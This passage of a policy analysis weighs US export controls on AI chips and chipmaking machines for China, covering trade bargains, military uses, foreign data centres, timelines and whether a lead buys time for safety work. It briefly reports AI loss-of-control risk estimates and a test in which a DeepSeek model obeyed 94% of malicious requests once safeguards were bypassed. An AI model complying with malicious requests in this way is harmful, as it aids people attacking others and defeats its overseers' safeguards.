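A government can also trade older chips for something it wants more. The United States needs Chinese rare earths, for example, and the H200 becomes less important every year. The compute of the 880,000 approved chips equals about 4% of what chipmakers are adding worldwide in 2026, but would be less than 1% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make in 2028. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older chips needed no further limits and that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

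The administration has linked the two issues before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the return of the H20 was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets. The H200 decision also followed a meeting between Trump and President Xi, as ABC News notes, though it isn't clear what China gave in return. The January rule puts conditions on the exporter, the buyer and the testing laboratory, but none on the Chinese government.

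A chip is worth trading only if the Chinese government wants it and the United States can give it up without much harm. The H200 meets the second condition better than the first. China hardly imported any H200s after it was allowed to buy them, so if it did concede something for that permission, the United States got a very good deal. It seems more likely that Chinese officials gave little for the H200 and would want HBM or Blackwells in return for any important concession.

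Such a deal would also be hard to enforce. China can stop exporting rare earths at any time, but the United States can't take back chips it has delivered. Delivering them in small batches would help, since each side could stop if the other broke its promise. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, the president couldn't offer Blackwell chips for a while, but Chinese negotiators would also have less reason to hold out for them.

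The United States might instead trade chips for cooperation on AI risks, such as limits on dangerous systems or shared warnings about accidents. Such an agreement could be worth far more than the H200s. But China would have to make promises that the United States could check, and want the chips enough to keep those promises after receiving them. If the United States sold the chips first and hoped for cooperation later, it would have less to offer.

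### Could a large lead be dangerous?

The last argument is that China might react dangerously to falling far behind. When one country tries to make itself safer by getting ahead, its rival can feel threatened and respond in ways that leave both worse off, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States would soon have AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, they might try to sabotage US data centres or steal US models before that happened. A smaller US lead might give them less reason to take such risks.

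If a blockade of Taiwan stopped TSMC's production, the United States would lose far more compute than China would. China would have more to lose from a blockade if its companies could also buy TSMC's best chips.

This would require China to accept a lasting dependence on TSMC and Nvidia, which it has been trying to avoid. A one-off sale of old H200s wouldn't create that dependence. Many things besides chips also affect Chinese leaders' decisions about Taiwan, so any effect on the risk of war is probably small.

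The amounts of compute also weaken the argument. All the approved H200s would raise China's share of the world's compute from about 6% to 8%, too little to reassure a government that feared American dominance. Sales large enough to reassure it might nearly end the American lead. China does object to the controls, and Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, called for cooperation to keep global supply chains stable, according to Advisor Perspectives. But a government desperate to close the gap would probably have let in the H200s.

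A narrower gap could also make the competition more dangerous. If two countries are nearly level, each has reason to fear that stopping to fix a safety problem would let the other overtake it. A country that is well ahead can wait a few months without being overtaken, though it may not choose to. Scott told the hearing that there would be a winner in the race and that losing was "not an option", which suggests he would not use a lead to slow down.

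## What is the case for tightening the controls?

Supporters of tighter controls argue that compute is the main US advantage over China in AI. In their view, selling China more compute would help its armed forces and cloud companies, and would leave the United States less time to make AI safe. Their case is strongest if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, while China is still short of chips. If it arrives in the 2030s, controls on chipmaking machines will matter much more than controls on chips.

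### Selling the main American advantage

McGuire argues that China at least equals the United States in everything AI needs except chips, so selling it chips would give away the one clear American advantage. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Chinese models are now so close to American ones that compute will very likely decide who wins. According to IFP, the 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered by January 2026 would provide about as much compute as a company the size of OpenAI has.

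The case for tighter controls has support in both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, jointly wrote to Nvidia objecting to a facility it was setting up in Shanghai, according to Reason's *Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks Attack Nvidia for Expanding Its Chinese Facility*, which defended the company. At the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of wanting to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Feith (2026), a former national security official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that smuggling and loopholes had potentially undermined years of bipartisan policy.

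Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay by the company that makes the Claude models, argues that a lead in compute is self-reinforcing. More chips let developers run more experiments and more of the AI models that now do some of the research. Anthropic thinks the United States could lead China by 12 to 24 months in 2028 if it stopped Chinese firms from smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models.

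The lower end of that range, 12 months, is plausible. By the rough formula given earlier, a 12-month lead requires about 13.5 times as much compute as China has, and the rest of the world will have about 15 times as much if the new rental rule works. A 24-month lead would require about 180 times as much, unless Chinese developers also learned much less from American models and research. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the question because it competes with Chinese developers and buys compute, which is in short supply.

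However, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones despite the large gap in compute. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls rest on a Cold War assumption that whoever has the best hardware advances fastest, and that this assumption fits AI less and less well. But about half of the compute in Zakaria's count of Chinese supply was smuggled or rented, so the small gap in models is partly due to chips that got past the controls.

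The amount sold matters too. The US would hardly give up its advantage by selling the chips that BIS has approved, but it could by regularly selling newer ones.

### Military and intelligence uses

Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, fears that a government with far better AI than anyone else's could watch its whole population and command armies of drones. He thinks it might even defeat another country's nuclear deterrent, for example by finding its submarines. He compares selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

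Recent discoveries have made the intelligence risk more concrete. On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because of advances in AI. McGuire connects this warning to chip smuggling in an article on the Senate hearing. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. If a Chinese company had found the weaknesses first, Chinese intelligence agencies might have kept them secret and used them.

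A lead helps defenders only if they can make repairs before others catch up. Some repairs are quick. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Replacing encryption takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch to newer standards in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after announcing the plan, and many organisations will be slower. In October, the best open-weight Chinese model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so even a few more months could protect many systems.

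The main weakness of the military argument is that an army may need few chips. A project like Kimi K3 uses about 1% of the compute available to Chinese companies. However scarce chips became, the Chinese government could supply its armed forces first and leave ordinary businesses to bear most of the shortage. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supports keeping advanced AI from the Chinese military but calls cutting off the whole market "a cure worse than the disease".

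Narrower controls would be hard to enforce, because the same chips and models serve civilians and soldiers. Tencent and Alibaba sell mostly to ordinary customers, yet the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any army can download them. Controls can still delay the Chinese military's access to better models, though they can't keep AI from it. They can also limit how many copies of a model it runs at once, which matters for work such as searching large amounts of software for flaws.

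China could also steal AI models that it can't build itself. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, said that Mythos wasn't publicly available, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws, which makes them even more attractive targets. A thief doesn't need to train a stolen model, so chip controls would protect the American lead much less if security at AI companies were poor.

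Critics also doubt that better AI would bring military dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, says Amodei asserts this more than he demonstrates it, and asks why a small lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the controls for aiming to stop China from gaining "unspecified advantages". The advantages in cyberattacks and code-breaking are now fairly specific, but claims about conquering other countries remain speculative.

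### Competing data centres abroad

In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large cluster of AI chips outside China. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. McGuire thinks this is mainly because Chinese companies can't get enough chips. With more chips, China could offer developing countries cheap, subsidised data centres.

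Those data centres could use Chinese chips, because every H200 used in China could free Ascends for export. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Chinese AI companies rely on licensed, smuggled and rented American chips, while Huawei and Alibaba fill foreign data centres with older chips. Their customers get second-tier but cheap models. In *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, the conservative think tank American Compass warns of a repeat of the past 25 years, in which it says the United States surrendered one industry after another to China.

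Huawei has few chips to spare now. McGuire mentions an American plan to sell 35,000 GB300s to the United Arab Emirates. To match them, Huawei would need about 240,000 Ascend 950s, or twice as many if each GB300 is a module with two processors. That would take 16% to 32% of its 2026 output. Huawei could supply a small project much more easily. 10,000 Ascends would take less than 1% of its output, and the project might win a foreign government's business for years.

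Tighter controls, such as the new licences for Malaysia and its neighbours, could also push foreign customers towards Huawei. *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (Castro, 2026) warns that sweeping restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help Chinese ones, and favours targeted enforcement. This danger is small while Huawei can't meet demand at home, but it will grow if China's memory makers catch up. Supporters of controls who worry about foreign markets therefore have good reason to want quick licensing for honest buyers outside China.

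### Time to make AI safe

Amodei argues that denying China chips and chipmaking tools for a few years would give democracies a "buffer" they could use to build AI more carefully. Anthropic expects that in a very close race, companies would skip safety tests and governments would be afraid to regulate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

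Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models how much a lead could improve safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore assumes that the leader can delay for a year without falling behind.

In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to progress from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. There is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it on the way. To keep this risk to about 1% a month, researchers must make the final model 57 times safer, which means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes nearly three months even if all of a company's compute goes into safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Gan's condition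 can be written as:

minimum productivity of safety research = 17.2 ÷ (18 + months of delay)

Productivity here is a fraction of its value in Gan's main scenario. Gan calculates the figure for a 12-month delay, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Delay the leader can afford | Time available | Minimum productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 72% |
| 12 months | 30 months | 57% |
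| 15 months | 33 months | 52% |
| 24 months | 42 months | 41% |

A longer lead makes safety possible even if the research is less productive than hoped, but the lead would have to grow a lot. By the earlier formula for the lag between models, blocking all the approved H200s and ending all foreign rentals would together add about three months, which lowers the minimum only from 57% to 52%. The true minimum is higher in every row, because companies must also use some of the time and compute to develop the models. Gan's inputs are forecasters' judgements, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

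Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough to show researchers what can go wrong.

However, a lead improves safety only if somebody uses it to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But American companies also race each other, so one that slows down alone may lose customers to another. Amodei accepts this and wants the same legal limits for all of them. Without such limits, a wider national lead might do very little to slow the companies down.

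Politicians might also prefer to extend the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises the idea that a country can win first and regulate later, a belief that assumes rivals can't quickly erase its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, finds that a lead provides time because the follower must first close the gap. It notes that a wider lead could also improve the leader's chances in an open race, which would work against restraint, but it doesn't model how the two effects combine.

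A country that falls further behind may take more risks, too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Chinese companies already seem less careful. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But players' choices in a game are weak evidence of how companies and governments would behave, and slower progress in China would still delay its most dangerous models.

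It is also unclear whether controls make cooperation on safety harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing countries will struggle to cooperate, while Anthropic thinks China would be more willing to negotiate if the United States were well ahead. Amodei wants to seek agreements with China while keeping the export controls. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents in September 2026 with most of the controls in place, so some cooperation is possible, though a hotline requires much less of either side than a limit on AI development would.

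### Controls on chipmaking machines

In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that controls on chipmaking equipment are the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China. A chip sold today will be out of date in a few years, but a lithography machine can keep printing chips for much longer, including designs that don't exist yet.

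The earlier example of a machine shortage shows the difference. Halving the memory wafers that China processes in 2030 would reduce Huawei's output that year by 6 to 9 million H100e, seven to ten times the compute in the 880,000 approved chips. The two amounts are similar as shares of Nvidia's growing output: about 1.5% to 4.5% in 2030 for the memory, and 4% in 2026 for the approved chips. But unlike a one-time sale of chips, the shortage would reduce Chinese output every year until China found other machines.

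McGuire thinks the present controls have slowed China but leave large gaps. The Netherlands and Japan haven't fully matched the American rules, so advanced Chinese factories can still get some foreign machines, parts and maintenance, and American toolmakers lose business to foreign competitors. He wants restrictions on China as a whole as well as on named companies, because lists of companies can't keep up with its new factories and complicated ownership. He would also suspend allied countries' exemptions from American rules until they adopt matching controls.

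This would put much of the burden on allies. ASML would lose sales and the Netherlands would risk Chinese retaliation, while American AI companies would gain most of the lead in computing power. Chatham House says that each change in US chip policy disrupts allies' plans and that they need a more consistent policy. The Dutch government could reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers when the United States has approved the export of so many AI chips to China. Allies would have less reason to object if the United States restricted its own companies as strictly.

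China could also retaliate by withholding rare earths. In *Nvidia*, an article for the conservative magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the plans for the November rule but asked whether Beijing would respond. The return of the H20 in 2025 suggests that rare earths have influenced American policy before. Cutting off supplies would hurt China too, by encouraging other countries to build their own refineries, just as American controls encourage China to build its own machines. But new refineries take years to build, so the United States and its allies would be safer if they secured other supplies before imposing the strictest controls.

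A ban on foreign machines would also give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. If Low and colleagues are right about how long Chinese immersion machines will take, a ban could hold China back for most of a decade, but probably not indefinitely.

### Short and long timelines

The value of a lead depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between countries. Amodei thinks this will very likely happen within the next several years, while China is still well behind in making advanced chips. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it now helps build its successors.

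If he is right that the critical period comes around 2028, the chips each country can use by then will matter most, so the United States should concentrate on restricting chip sales and rentals and stopping smuggling. New controls on machines would have almost no effect by then. The main drawbacks of controls, such as lost customers and greater Chinese self-sufficiency, would also have little effect by then. Even a lead of a few months could be valuable, because the leader could use its AI to pull further ahead. Short timelines would also leave little time for safety research and make racing more tempting. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

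If AI improved more slowly and reached that point only in the late 2030s, the H200s sold in 2026 would be worthless by then. China might have its own advanced machines, and the controls could have helped it to develop them. Strengths other than compute would also have had more time to matter. Brookings, a Washington think tank, accepts that the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to human-level AI mattered. But it says China is putting more effort into efficient models, wide adoption and robots.

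| | Very powerful AI by about 2028 | Not before the late 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking H200 sales | Helps a little | Makes almost no difference |
| Blocking newer chips, smuggling and rentals | Helps most | Has little lasting effect |
| Restricting machines | Comes too late | Helps only until China can make its own |
| Faster Chinese self-sufficiency | Comes too late to matter | Could outweigh the benefits |

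Controls on chipmaking machines would be most useful between these two cases, from about 2029 to the mid-2030s. By then the controls would have had time to reduce China's chip output, and China would probably still lack good machines of its own.
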